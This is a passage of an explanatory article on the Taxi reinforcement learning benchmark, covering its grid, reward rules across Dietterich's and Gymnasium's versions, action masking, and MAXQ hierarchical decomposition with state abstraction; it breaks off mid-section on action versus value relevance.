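# The Taxi Benchmark in Reinforcement Learning and Its Use in Detecting Shortcuts

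## The Taxi task, its rules and its versions

In the Taxi task, a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid must pick up a passenger at one landmark and drop them off at another. The task is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to act from rewards and penalties. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich devised it in the late 1990s and used it in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) to show what a learner gains when a programmer divides a problem into parts. Taxi is now a common first exercise for students and a test bed that needs little computing power. Some researchers use it to study how a trained program picks its actions. In one study, researchers planted a misleading clue in the task to test whether a method could detect a program that relied on it.

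Taxi suits this kind of work because it is small enough for a person to list every situation the taxi can be in and work out the best action in each. But the rules in Dietterich's paper differ slightly from those in Gymnasium, the free software library where most newcomers now encounter the task, and some of the differences change the score.

### States, policies and returns

At each step, the learner, called the agent, observes the current state of the task, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that may be negative. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Dietterich defines as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, P₀⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s′|s, a) is the reward for that transition. P₀(s) is the probability that an episode, one run of the task from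 start to finish, begins in s. "Markov" means that the future depends only on the current state and the agent's actions from then on, regardless of how the agent reached that state.

A policy, written π, assigns an action to each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in one episode. The value of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows the policy:

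$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\{r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s, \pi\}$$

The value of an action, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. An agent with these values for the best possible policy could act perfectly by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates them by trial and error. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. When it has taken action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in s′, it changes a single entry:

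$$Q(s,a) := (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves from the old estimate towards the new one in the square brackets. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, but with γ = 1 the table estimates undiscounted returns.

Suppose every entry starts at zero, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.95, and the taxi makes its first correct delivery, for a reward of 20. The entry for that drop-off rises from 0 to 2. The entry for the move just before it gains nothing until the taxi makes that move again, when the bracket comes to −1 + 0.95 × 2 = 0.9 instead of −1. The effect of the delivery spreads back towards the start in this way, one step at a time, and Dietterich says that learning an undivided task is slow because this path is long. He also cites proofs that the table converges to the best possible values if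 the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

### The grid and its 500 states

The map below comes from the *Taxi* documentation page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium. A colon marks an open border between two squares and a vertical bar marks a wall.

```
+---------+
|R: | : :G|
| : | : : |
| : : : : |
| | : | : |
|Y| : |B: |
+---------+
```

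Rows and columns are numbered from zero, starting at the top left. The red landmark R is at row 0, column 0, the green landmark G at row 0, column 4, the yellow landmark Y at row 4, column 0, and the blue landmark B at row 4, column 3. The grid has three interior walls, each two squares long. One comes down from the top edge between columns 1 and 2. The other two rise from the bottom edge, between columns 0 and 1 and between columns 2 and 3. All three block only east–west travel, and the middle row has no walls. Y and B are three columns apart on the bottom row, but because of the walls the taxi needs seven moves to get between them: two up, three across and two down.

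The agent has six actions. It can move one square south, north, east or west, pick up the passenger, or drop the passenger off. A move into a wall leaves the taxi where it is but still uses a step.

A state consists of the taxi's row, its column, the passenger's location (one of the four landmarks, or inside the taxi) and the destination. That gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 combinations, but not all of them can occur. In Gymnasium, an episode never starts with the passenger at the destination, and it ends as soon as the taxi drops the passenger off there. This rules out the 100 combinations in which passenger and destination coincide, except for the four in which the taxi is on the same square, having just dropped the passenger off. The Farama Foundation therefore counts 404 reachable states. An episode can start in 300 of them, because the taxi can be on any of 25 squares, the passenger at any of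 four landmarks, and the destination at any of the other three.

The agent receives the four facts as one whole number, which the software computes as ((row × 5 + column) × 5 + passenger) × 4 + destination, with R, G, Y and B coded 0 to 3 and "in the taxi" coded 4. If the taxi is on the square just below R and a passenger waiting at R is bound for B, the state is ((1 × 5 + 0) × 5 + 0) × 4 + 3 = 103. If the passenger is bound for Y instead, the state is 102. An agent that uses a table treats these as two unrelated labels, so it has to learn to drive up to R separately for each.

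### One episode under two sets of rules

For example, an episode can start in state 103. The taxi moves north to R and picks up the passenger. It then drives two squares south, three east and two south to B, and drops the passenger off. This solution takes ten actions, the fewest possible from that state.

Dietterich subtracts 1 point for every action, including the delivery, and adds 20 for a successful delivery, so a ten-action episode has a return of 20 − 10 = 10. Gymnasium subtracts 1 only for steps that trigger no other reward, so the same episode has a return of 20 − 9 = 11. With a discount factor of 0.95, a Q-learning agent's table would hold about 5.2 for the same start, because the 20 points are discounted over nine steps.

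The starting positions also differ. Dietterich draws the destination from all four landmarks, so in a quarter of episodes the passenger is already at the destination. The taxi must still pick the passenger up and put them down, "to keep things uniform". Gymnasium excludes these starts.

| | Dietterich | Farama Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action | −1 | −1 |
| Correct delivery, net | +19 | +20 |
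| Illegal pickup or drop-off | −10 | −10 |
| Passenger may start at the destination | yes | no |
| Possible starts | 400 | 300 |
| Return of the ten-action episode | 10 | 11 |
| Average return of a perfect policy | 8.56 | 7.93 |

The averages in the last row are calculated from the shortest routes on the map over all possible starts. Dietterich's version has the higher average, reversing the order in the row above, because its easy starts more than make up for the extra point it deducts on delivery. Comparing scores across the two versions therefore introduces a gap of about 0.6 that is unrelated to how well the agents learned.

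In Gymnasium a perfect policy earns between 3 and 15 points, depending on the start. The usual time limit ends an episode after 200 steps, which Gymnasium reports as a truncation, while a delivery ends it with a termination. A taxi that drives into the same wall until the limit has a return of −200, and one that keeps attempting an illegal pickup has a return of −2,000. An agent that drives perfectly from 299 of the 300 starts and gets stuck at a wall from the other averages about 7.2. Judged by that average alone, it looks the same as an agent that wastes a little under one step per episode.

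### Dropping the passenger at the wrong landmark

Both sets of rules put a penalty of 10 on pickups and drop-offs that the taxi attempts "illegally". A pickup on an empty square is plainly illegal, and so is a drop-off with nobody aboard. But it is unclear from the word "illegally" what happens when the agent drops off a passenger at Y who is bound for B. One would expect this error from an agent that has misread the destination, so it matters what reward the agent receives for it.

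The clearest evidence comes from gmgn, a library in the programming language Rust whose developers say its Taxi mirrors Gymnasium's third version. In its code, a drop-off at a wrong landmark incurs the ordinary 1-point penalty and leaves the passenger there. The episode continues, and the taxi can pick the passenger up again. A drop-off incurs a 10-point penalty only if the taxi is away from all four landmarks or has no passenger aboard.

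A port is second-hand evidence for the original, and a comment in this one contradicts its code. According to the comment, the episode ends after a drop-off "at any location", but the code ends it only after a correct one. Gymnasium's documentation supports part of the rule. In describing an optional setting, the Farama Foundation mentions a passenger whom the taxi drops off at the landmark where it found them and then picks up again. That could not happen if every drop-off ended the episode or if the passenger stayed in the taxi. The evidence for the 1-point penalty comes only from the port.

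Other implementations differ. In CSuite, another collection of test environments with a Taxi task, dropping the passenger at the wrong location counts as illegal and carries a penalty of 10.

The difference is large enough to affect what one can infer from a return. Suppose the taxi in the ten-action episode first takes its passenger from R to Y, drops them there, picks them up again and then drives to B. Under the port's rule, the return falls from 11 to 5. If the wrong drop-off instead gave a reward of −10 and the passenger stayed aboard, the return would fall to −3. Under the port's rule, a detour to the wrong landmark is hard to distinguish from six wasted moves by the return alone, so one has to watch where the taxi goes.

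### The action mask

Gymnasium also gives the agent an action mask, a row of six ones and zeros that marks which actions would change the current state. If the taxi is just below R and its passenger is still waiting at R, the mask allows north, south and east. It rules out west, because the grid ends there, as well as pickup and drop-off.

The Farama Foundation's tutorial *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment* applies the mask at three points in Q-learning. When the agent explores, on 10 per cent of steps, it chooses at random from the permitted actions. When it picks the action with the highest entry in its table, it considers only permitted actions. When it updates an entry, it takes the maximum over the actions permitted in the next state. The tutorial compares agents with and without the mask over 12 runs of 5,000 episodes each, and attributes faster and steadier learning to the mask,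 as one would expect, since an agent without it has to discover each wall and each illegal pickup by trial and error.

Gymnasium's action mask allows only actions that change the state. Dropping the passenger at the wrong landmark changes the state, so the mask permits a drop-off at any of the four landmarks while the passenger is aboard. An agent that uses the mask avoids every 10-point penalty for illegal pickups and drop-offs, but it can still leave the passenger at the wrong landmark.

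The tutorial's code updates the agent's table only on steps that do not end the episode, so the 20 points for delivery never enter the table. The agent can still learn the right route, because its entry for the correct drop-off stays at the initial zero while the entries for the alternatives fall below zero. However, the values are wrong. For the first move of the ten-action episode, the table would settle near −7.4, while the true discounted value is 5.2. Anyone who needs accurate values, and not just a working policy, has to move the update so that it covers the last step.

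### From Gym to Taxi-v4

Taxi reached most of its users through Gym, a library from OpenAI. Towers, Kwiatkowski, Terry and colleagues (2024) report in *Gymnasium* that OpenAI's staff stopped maintaining Gym in 2021 and that it has had no updates since October 2022. Gymnasium replaced it and had been downloaded over 18 million times by May 2025, according to the current version of the paper.

The library and the task have separate version numbers. The task's first revision, Taxi-v1, removed a square from the list of landmarks and added a check on the passenger's location. Taxi-v2 ruled out starts in which the passenger is already at the destination, so scores on earlier versions include some very short trips. Taxi-v3 corrected the map. Release 0.25.0 of the library later added the action mask without changing the task's version number.

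For a long time the software offered only a deterministic Taxi. An earlier edition of the Farama Foundation's *Taxi* page gives every transition a probability of 1 and lists Dietterich's "fickle" version, in which the passenger may change destination on the way, as still to be added. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026), release 1.2.0 added the fickle version on 27 June 2025, along with a rain setting that sometimes makes the taxi slip sideways. Both are off by default.

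The rain setting in Taxi-v3 did not behave as documented. Release 1.3.0, on 22 April 2026, corrected it and changed the task's version to Taxi-v4, the newest in the release notes. The Farama Foundation gives this correction as the only reason for the new version, so results from the ordinary Taxi-v3, without rain, should carry over to Taxi-v4. Anyone who trained an agent with rain on Taxi-v3 would have to repeat the experiment.

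## How the task divides into subtasks

The taxi must fetch the passenger before it can deliver them, and each half consists of driving to a landmark and then taking one more action. Dietterich uses the task as his main example because it divides easily. In MAXQ, his method for hierarchical reinforcement learning, a programmer splits an MDP into subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. The value of a state also splits into a sum, with one term for each level of the hierarchy.

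Taxi illustrates three needs he wanted such a method to meet. One is temporal abstraction, which means treating a course of action as a single step however long it lasts. The drive to the passenger takes between zero and eight moves, but the top-level policy consists of only two decisions, to get the passenger and then to deliver the passenger. Another is state abstraction, which means ignoring facts that make no difference. The destination does not affect any move while the taxi is fetching the passenger. While the taxi is driving to a landmark, only its own position and that landmark matter, not whether anyone is aboard.

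The remaining need is subtask sharing, which lets the agent learn a skill once and reuse it. A flat Q-learning agent in Gymnasium has to learn the way to B four times, three times for picking up a passenger there (once for each possible destination) and once for dropping a passenger off.

### Subtasks and the task graph

Dietterich defines a subtask Mᵢ as a triple ⟨Tᵢ, Aᵢ, R̃ᵢ⟩. Tᵢ is a termination predicate that classifies every state of the MDP as active or terminal. The agent can run the subtask's policy only in active states, and the subtask ends as soon as the agent enters a terminal one.

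Aᵢ is the set of actions the agent may use in the subtask. These can be primitive actions, such as moving north, or other subtasks, which the subtask calls as one part of a program calls another. No subtask may call itself, directly or through other subtasks.

The pseudo-reward R̃ᵢ is a number that the programmer assigns to each terminal state to mark how desirable it is to end there. In his experiments, Dietterich assigned 0 to successful terminal states and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to the rest. The agent uses pseudo-rewards only while it learns, and they do not count toward its return.

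Taxi has four composite subtasks:

| Subtask | Ends when | May call |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the whole task is complete | Get, Put |
| Get | the passenger is in the taxi | Navigate(passenger's location), Pickup |
| Put | the passenger is out of the taxi at the destination | Navigate(destination), Putdown |
| Navigate(t) | the taxi is at landmark t | North, South, East, West |

Dietterich draws these relations as a task graph, with a line from each subtask to everything it may call. Get and Put share Navigate, so both have a line to it. The parameter t in Navigate(t) stands for the passenger's location when Get calls Navigate and for the destination when Put does. Formally, each of the four values of t defines a separate subtask, so a parameter with many values would give the agent many more subtasks to learn.

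The task graph does not specify the order in which subtasks are called, so the agent has to learn it. The end conditions make this easier by limiting which subtasks are available. Get is active only while the passenger is outside the taxi, so once the passenger is aboard, Root can call only Put.

In the ten-action episode, Root calls Get, Get calls Navigate(R), and the taxi moves north. This completes Navigate(R), so control returns to Get, which ends with the pickup. Root then calls Put, Put calls Navigate(B), which takes seven moves, and the drop-off ends both Put and Root. The agent keeps a stack of the subtasks in progress. After every primitive action, it checks whether any of them has ended, and if one has, it abandons everything that subtask had called.

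The task graph also gives the agent knowledge that a flat learner has to discover. Because the programmer has tied the target of Put to the destination, Put cannot send the taxi to any other landmark. An agent with this hierarchy could not learn to choose where to drive from some other feature that merely matched the destination during training.

### The value of a state as a sum

Let V(i, s) be the return that the agent can expect from state s until subtask i ends. Let Q(i, s, a) be the expected return over the same period if the agent begins with a, which may be a primitive action or a whole subtask. Dietterich splits this quantity at the moment when a ends:

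$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

V(a, s) covers the rewards that arrive while a is running. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the expected return for completing subtask i after that. In full, under a policy π, it is

$$C^{\pi}(i,s,a) = \sum_{s',N} P_i^{\pi}(s',N \mid s,a)\,\gamma^{N}\,Q^{\pi}(i,s',\pi_i(s'))$$

Here s′ is the state in which a ends and N is the number of steps a took. The probability is over both s′ and N because the number of steps a subtask takes can vary. An MDP with actions of variable length is called a semi-Markov decision process, and Dietterich proves that every subtask in a hierarchy is one. His Taxi example uses undiscounted returns, so γ is 1 and the factor γᴺ disappears.

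For a composite subtask, V(i, s) is the Q value of the action its policy chooses. For a primitive action, it is the expected immediate reward. The agent therefore needs to store only the C values of the subtasks and the V values of the primitive actions, and it can compute the other values by working through the graph.

Dietterich's example state, s, is the start of the ten-action episode. From the bottom of the graph upwards, the calculation runs as follows:

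- The move north costs 1 point, so V(North, s) = −1.
- That move completes the drive to R, so C(Navigate(R), s, North) = 0 and V(Navigate(R), s) = −1 + 0 = −1.
- Get still needs the pickup, so C(Get, s, Navigate(R)) = −1 and V(Get, s) = −1 − 1 = −2.
- Root still needs seven moves and a drop-off, which cost 8 points and earn 20, so C(Root, s, Get) = 12 and V(Root, s) = −2 + 12 = 10.

The value of the state is the sum of one primitive reward and three completion values:

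$$V(\text{Root},s) = -1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10$$

Once the passenger is aboard, the 12 breaks down in the same way. The first move south subtracts 1 point, the other six moves to B subtract 6, and the drop-off adds 19. Nothing remains to be done in Root after that, so the sum is −1 − 6 + 19 + 0 = 12. The −6 is the total reward for the rest of the drive to B, and it would be the same for an empty taxi on its way to collect someone there. This is why Get and Put can share one set of values for Navigate.

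To learn the completion values, the agent runs a, notes where it ended and how long it took, and makes an update much like the one in Q-learning:

$$C(i,s,a) := (1-\alpha)\,C(i,s,a) + \alpha\,\gamma^{N} \max_{a'}\bigl[V(a',s') + C(i,s',a')\bigr]$$

The reward for a itself is not in the bracket because V(a, s) already includes it. Dietterich proves that all levels of the hierarchy can learn at once. Root can start learning before Navigate has found the shortest routes, as long as Navigate eventually finds them.

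If the agent included pseudo-rewards in its only set of completion values, an invented penalty of −100 would distort the value of every subtask higher in the hierarchy. The agent therefore keeps two sets. It uses the set with pseudo-rewards to choose actions inside a subtask, and the set without them to calculate the subtask's value for the subtask that called it.

### Optimal, hierarchically optimal and recursively optimal

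An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy for the MDP. A hierarchically optimal policy has the highest expected return among the policies the hierarchy allows. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy is optimal for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. MAXQ guarantees only recursive optimality, the weakest of the three.

A hierarchy can rule out the optimal policy because a subtask, once called, normally runs to its end. In the fickle version of Taxi, a taxi carrying out Navigate(B) drives on to B even if the passenger changes the destination to Y. The agent can avoid this by starting again from Root at every step and choosing the best primitive action. Dietterich reports that this makes the agent's performance optimal in the fickle version but requires learning values for the upper levels in every state.

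He shows the gap between hierarchical and recursive optimality with a maze of two rooms joined by two doors. A robot starts in the left room and must reach a goal in the right one. It can move north, south or east, and it loses 1 point for every move. The programmer defines two subtasks, Exit and GotoGoal. Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room by either door, and GotoGoal covers the rest of the way. Both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0.

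The goal is two moves from the square beyond the upper door and six from the square beyond the lower door. But the best policy for Exit, taken alone, is to leave by whichever door is nearer. Suppose the robot needs two moves to get through the lower door and four to get through the upper one. It takes the lower door and loses 2 + 6 = 8 points in all, when it would have lost only 4 + 2 = 6 by taking the upper door. A policy that always uses the upper door fits the same hierarchy and earns more, but it is not recursively optimal, because from some squares it does not take the shortest way out.

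Pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one would fix the fault. However, these are the true values of the two squares, and a programmer who knew them in advance would already have solved much of the problem. Dietterich describes a procedure by Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin that starts with guesses at these values, solves the whole problem, corrects the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it does not always take less time than solving the undivided problem.

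A poor guess at the pseudo-rewards can make the robot perform much worse. Suppose the square just inside the upper door carries a penalty of L points, and the programmer forces the robot to use that door by giving the lower one a pseudo-reward of −10L. The robot then incurs the penalty every time. Since L can be any size, there is no limit to how much worse a recursively optimal policy can be than a hierarchically optimal one.

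Dietterich accepted this risk because it lets the agent solve each subtask without regard to the task that called it. In the maze, the best door depends on where the goal is, so a hierarchically optimal Exit would need the goal's position in its state, and the agent would have to learn what to do for each goal position. With a pseudo-reward of 0 at both doors, Exit needs only the robot's position, and the agent can reuse the same policy for any goal, though it works better for some goals than for others. State abstraction and subtask sharing both depend on solving subtasks independently of the tasks that call them.

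In ordinary Taxi, a recursively optimal policy is also optimal for the task as a whole, because each subtask can end in only one way. Navigate(t) can end only at t, Get only at the passenger's landmark with the passenger aboard, and Put only when the passenger has been delivered. The shortest way to complete each subtask is therefore also the best for the whole task. Dietterich notes that earlier researchers had overlooked the problem with recursive optimality because they worked with subtasks that had a single terminal state. For the same reason, ordinary Taxi cannot be used to measure how much an agent loses by settling for recursive optimality.

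### Options and abstract machines

*Algorithms for Batch Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists MAXQ as one of three major approaches to hierarchical reinforcement learning that researchers developed more or less independently. The other two are options and hierarchies of abstract machines (HAMs). In both, the programmer specifies behaviour, whereas in MAXQ the programmer specifies goals.

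An option is a policy together with rules for where it may start and when it stops. In the simple form that Dietterich discusses, the programmer writes these policies and the agent learns only which option to run in each state. For Taxi, the programmer would have to write the routes to the four landmarks by hand. In a hierarchy of abstract machines, which Parr and Russell introduced, the programmer writes small machines that can call one another and that include choice states, where the agent must learn the right action. The programmer can leave anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything for the agent to learn.

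| | The programmer supplies | The agent learns | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options (simple form) | a complete policy for each subtask | which option to run | hierarchically optimal |
| Abstract machines | a partial program | what to do in the choice states | hierarchically optimal |
| MAXQ | end conditions, permitted actions, pseudo-rewards | a policy for every subtask | recursively optimal |

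If the agent can choose primitive actions as well as options, the guarantee extends to full optimality, but the options may then slow learning instead of speeding it up.

Options and abstract machines can also express instructions that MAXQ cannot, such as "take five steps east and stop". A MAXQ subtask has no memory of its own and can end only when something in the state has changed, so the programmer would have to add a step counter to the state.

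Dietterich tested how much this matters by translating into MAXQ a hierarchy that Parr had written for a large maze of halls and obstacles. He could translate most of the hierarchy, but not all of it. The MAXQ agent had to store 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for flat Q-learning and 4,300 for Parr's method, because almost every fact about the maze was relevant and state abstraction could remove little. It still learned about ten times faster than flat Q-learning. Taxi suits MAXQ far better because much of its state is irrelevant at any given moment.

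Later work distinguishes less sharply between options, abstract machines and MAXQ subtasks. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes the different methods in terms of options and treats the behaviour between two choice states of an abstract machine as an implicit option. Dietterich himself describes a MAXQ subtask policy as an option that stops with probability 0 in active states and 1 in terminal states.

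### Taking account of what happens after a subtask

In Dietterich's analysis, a designer has to choose between hierarchical optimality and subtasks that can ignore most of the state. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, show that in many cases an agent can have both. They start from a sum with three parts:

$$Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e$$

Q_r is the expected return while the chosen action runs, and Q_c is the return from then until the current subtask ends. These correspond to V and C in MAXQ. Q_e is the return after the subtask ends. For the move north in the worked example, Q_r is −1, Q_c is 0 and Q_e is 11 (−1 for the pickup plus 12 for the delivery). A MAXQ agent could obtain the 11 by adding the completion values of Get and Root, but it doesn't use that value when choosing moves within Navigate.

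Q_e is hard to learn directly because it depends on nearly every fact in the state, almost any of which may matter later. Marthi and colleagues instead have their agent learn the exit distribution, which gives the probability that the subtask will end in each possible state. The agent takes the values of those states from the calling subtask and calculates Q_e as their average, weighted by the probabilities.

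The agent can often skip even this step. If the subtask ends in the same state whatever the agent does, Q_e adds the same amount to every action's value, so it doesn't affect which action is best. This is true of navigation in Taxi. It would not be true if the taxi had a fuel gauge, because the route would affect how much fuel was left on arrival.

Marthi and colleagues changed the task to make the exit state matter. Two passengers wait on a six-by-six grid, each with a level of generosity that sets the reward for serving them, and the taxi chooses which one to take. After a delivery, either the episode ends or new passengers appear and the taxi continues from its current position, so a trip to a remote corner has a drawback that the fare does not reflect.

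The researchers compared three learners on this task, which has 15,552 states, and averaged each over ten runs. The recursively optimal learner ended slightly below the other two because it accepted generous passengers with remote destinations too often. The new method did slightly better than an older one that learns Q_e directly.

The gain was larger when the researchers added traffic, which had ten possible levels and a toll that depended on the level. The agent had trouble learning which passenger to choose until they let it ignore the part of the future that its choice could not affect. It then learned as fast as it had without traffic. But this method requires the programmer to specify which variables a subtask can affect and which matter to the task that calls it. When both traffic and dangerous squares could affect the route, the researchers found no exact solution that kept the exit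 distribution small and suggested approximations instead.

### What the programmer must supply

A MAXQ programmer defines the subtasks, including when each one ends, which endings count as success, which actions it may use and what its parameters stand for. To benefit from state abstraction, the programmer also decides which facts each subtask can ignore. The agent then learns the policies. Dietterich compares designing hierarchies by hand to early work on belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another. Experts first drew them by hand, and researchers later found ways to learn them from data. Dietterich hoped the same would happen with hierarchies.

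In his own experiments, he found it easy to make mistakes in the end conditions. Suppose the robot in the two-room maze can also move west, and the programmer lets the subtask for the right room succeed when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. A programmer might do this because the subtask for the left room also ends when the robot leaves. But a robot that has just come through a door can then succeed fastest by stepping back out. Root sends it in again, and unless it starts close to the goal, it goes back and forth forever. The programmer can prevent this by counting only reaching the goal as success.

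A similar problem arose in Parr's maze, where Dietterich had to specify that a robot leaving a hallway must exit at a different intersection from the one where it entered. Otherwise, the learner would always have preferred to take one step back. An agent that uses abstract machines avoids this error because it judges each choice by its effect on the whole task, and stepping back does not bring the final goal closer.

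A programmer could make the same kind of mistake in Taxi by letting Navigate(t) end at any landmark instead of only at t. After the taxi picks up a passenger at R who is going to B, Navigate(B) already counts as finished, so Put cannot call it. Put can then choose only Putdown, and the taxi never leaves R. A flat learner has no end condition that prevents it from driving to B, though it may be slow to find the way.

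## Which facts matter before and after pickup

Dividing Taxi into subtasks gives the agent fewer values to learn and store than flat Q-learning only if the subtasks ignore facts that make no difference to them. Dietterich counts 14,000 values that a MAXQ agent has to store if every subtask sees the full state, compared with 3,000 for flat Q-learning (six actions in each of 500 states). Navigate alone accounts for 8,000 of the 14,000, because it needs a value for each of four moves, in each of 500 states, for each of four targets.

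For each subtask, the programmer splits the state variables into a set X that the subtask uses and a set Y that it leaves out. States that differ only in Y then share the same values and the same choice of action. This can cause problems if the subtask needs a variable in Y, so Dietterich gives five conditions under which the agent can still learn the recursively optimal policy with state abstraction.

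### The five conditions

Max node irrelevance lets a whole subtask ignore a variable. "Max node" is Dietterich's name for a subtask in his diagrams, because the agent picks the action with the maximum value there. Dietterich, in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper, calls the same condition "subtask irrelevance". With x for the visible variables and y for the ignored ones, it requires that

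$$P^{\pi}(x',y',N \mid x,y,a) = P^{\pi}(x',N \mid x,a)\cdot P^{\pi}(y' \mid y,a)$$

$$V^{\pi}(a,x,y_1) = V^{\pi}(a,x,y_2)$$

The first equation means that the ignored variables don't affect how the visible ones change or the number of steps N the action takes. The second means that they don't affect the reward received while the action runs. The pseudo-rewards must not depend on them either.

Both equations have to hold for every policy the lower subtasks might follow, as long as those policies also ignore y. To check this, the programmer only has to look at the primitive actions, end conditions and pseudo-rewards below the subtask. In Navigate(t), the result of a move depends on the walls and the taxi's position, and the subtask ends when the taxi reaches t, so Navigate can ignore both the passenger's location and the destination. This reduces its 8,000 values to 400 (four moves, 25 squares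 and four targets). Get can ignore the destination for the same reason.

Leaf irrelevance is a weaker condition that applies to primitive actions. An action's expected immediate reward must be the same for every value of y, though the resulting state may differ. Every move has a reward of −1 in every state, so the agent needs one value for each of the four moves instead of 500. Pickup and Putdown need two values each, one for legal attempts and one for illegal ones.

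Result distribution irrelevance applies to what Dietterich calls funnel actions, which start from many states and end in only a few. If subtask j leads to the same result from two states s₁ and s₂ that differ only in y, so that

$$P^{\pi}(s' \mid s_1, j) = P^{\pi}(s' \mid s_2, j) \quad \text{for all } s',$$

then the agent can use the same completion value for both. Wherever the taxi starts, Get ends with the taxi at the passenger's landmark and the passenger aboard. The return still to come depends only on that landmark and the destination, so Root needs 16 completion values for Get instead of 500.

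The termination condition applies when finishing a subtask always finishes the subtask that called it. The completion value is then zero because nothing remains to be done, so the agent need not store it. For example, when Put delivers the passenger, Root is also complete.

Shielding removes states in which the agent can never call a subtask because a task above it in the task graph has already ended. Root needs no value for Put while the passenger is outside the taxi, because Put is unavailable then. When the passenger is aboard, the termination condition makes the value zero. Together, shielding and the termination condition remove all 500 of Root's completion values for Put.

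This last saving depends on what happens when the agent tries to drop a passenger at the wrong landmark. Under the rule in the Rust port of Gymnasium's Taxi, an agent still learning Put could leave a passenger bound for B at Y. Put cannot call Pickup, so the programmer would have to let Put end there, and Root would then need completion values for fetching the passenger again.

### From 14,000 values to 632

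The table lists every value in Dietterich's count. The first two rows are rewards of primitive actions, and the others are completion values.

| Values stored | Full state | With abstraction | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves | 2,000 | 4 | leaf irrelevance |
| Pickup and Putdown | 1,000 | 4 | leaf irrelevance |
| Moves within Navigate | 8,000 | 400 | max node irrelevance |
| Navigate within Get | 500 | 4 | max node and result distribution irrelevance |
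| Pickup within Get | 500 | 100 | max node irrelevance |
| Get within Root | 500 | 16 | result distribution irrelevance |
| Navigate within Put | 500 | 4 | max node and result distribution irrelevance |
| Putdown within Put | 500 | 100 | max node irrelevance |
| Put within Root | 500 | 0 | termination and shielding |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 | |

Pickup within Get still needs 100 values, one for each combination of taxi square and passenger landmark. If the taxi attempts a pickup on the wrong square, it then has to drive to the passenger, and the length of that drive depends on both positions.

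A flat learner needs the destination from the first step because its value for a move covers everything up to the end of the episode, including the second trip. MAXQ can leave the destination out of Get because it stores the return from the second trip separately, in the 16 values that Root holds for Get.

Dietterich proves that a MAXQ agent with these abstractions still converges to the recursively optimal policy. The agent learns each shared value from a mixture of states, because the ignored facts differ from one visit to the next. The conditions ensure that every state in the mixture gives the same result on average. The proof also requires the agent to explore without using the ignored facts. An agent that chose exploratory actions by counting visits to each of the 500 full states would violate this requirement.

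The programmer can apply the conditions without solving the task, knowing only what a single step does, what reward it gives and when each subtask ends. Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, later achieved safe state abstraction with hierarchical optimality and demonstrated it on two variants of Taxi.

### What each stage requires

These conditions determine what an agent needs to know in Taxi, whether or not it uses a hierarchy. The table lists this for each stage, with separate columns for the best action and the value of the state.

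| Feature | Best action before pickup | State value before pickup | Best action after pickup | State value after pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi's position | matters | matters | matters | matters |
| Passenger's landmark | matters | matters | no longer in the state | no longer in the state |
| Destination | does not matter | matters | matters | matters |

The passenger variable also tells the agent whether pickup has happened. A policy therefore has to distinguish only 200 situations: 100 before pickup (25 squares × 4 landmarks) and 100 after it (25 squares × 4 destinations). The two columns on actions also show how a sound policy should respond when someone changes only one feature.

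On some squares, the destination makes no difference to the action even with the passenger aboard. In the pocket between the two lower walls at the bottom of the map (rows 3 and 4 of columns 1 and 2), the taxi has to drive north whatever the destination.

Ties cause a different complication. If the passenger is at R and the taxi is at row 2, column 1, moving north and moving west are equally good. A flat learner may learn to go north for passengers bound for B and west for passengers bound for G. Its choice then depends on the destination, which it doesn't need before pickup, but both routes are optimal. Changing the action with the destination before pickup is a sign of error only if one of the actions is worse than the other.

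Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, looked for this pattern in what agents had learned. They call a set of variables Y policy irrelevant at state s if one action is optimal in every state that matches s on the remaining variables X:

$$\exists a\;\;\forall s' \models [s]_X\;\;\forall a' \quad Q^*(s',a) \ge Q^*(s',a')$$

Because the definition requires only that some shared action be optimal, ties do not count against it.

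In their version of Taxi, a move slips sideways with probability 0.2, and the destination changes with probability 0.3 once the passenger is aboard and the taxi sets off. They ran Q-learning 25 times, for about 75,000 steps each, and used a standard statistical test to compare the learned action values across runs. Each square gets a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.05 means the destination matters there.

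While the passenger was waiting at R, every square scored above that threshold. The scores were close to 1 where the taxi had a single best action and varied more widely where two actions tied. Once the passenger was aboard, the scores were close to 0 everywhere except on the four squares of the pocket.

Jong and Stone then sampled 20 trips and had a program derive general rules from the states in those trips. One typical rule was that the destination matters only when the passenger is in the taxi, which matches the table. Another rule wrongly treated the taxi's row as irrelevant when the taxi is in the rightmost column with a passenger aboard. Driving west is usually best there, but the taxi needs to go north if the passenger is bound for G.

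### Relevance to the action and relevance to the value

Before pickup, the destination affects how much an agent can expect to earn but not what it should do. The reason is clearest if one writes the value of an action before pickup as two parts, using Dietterich's rewards and no discounting:

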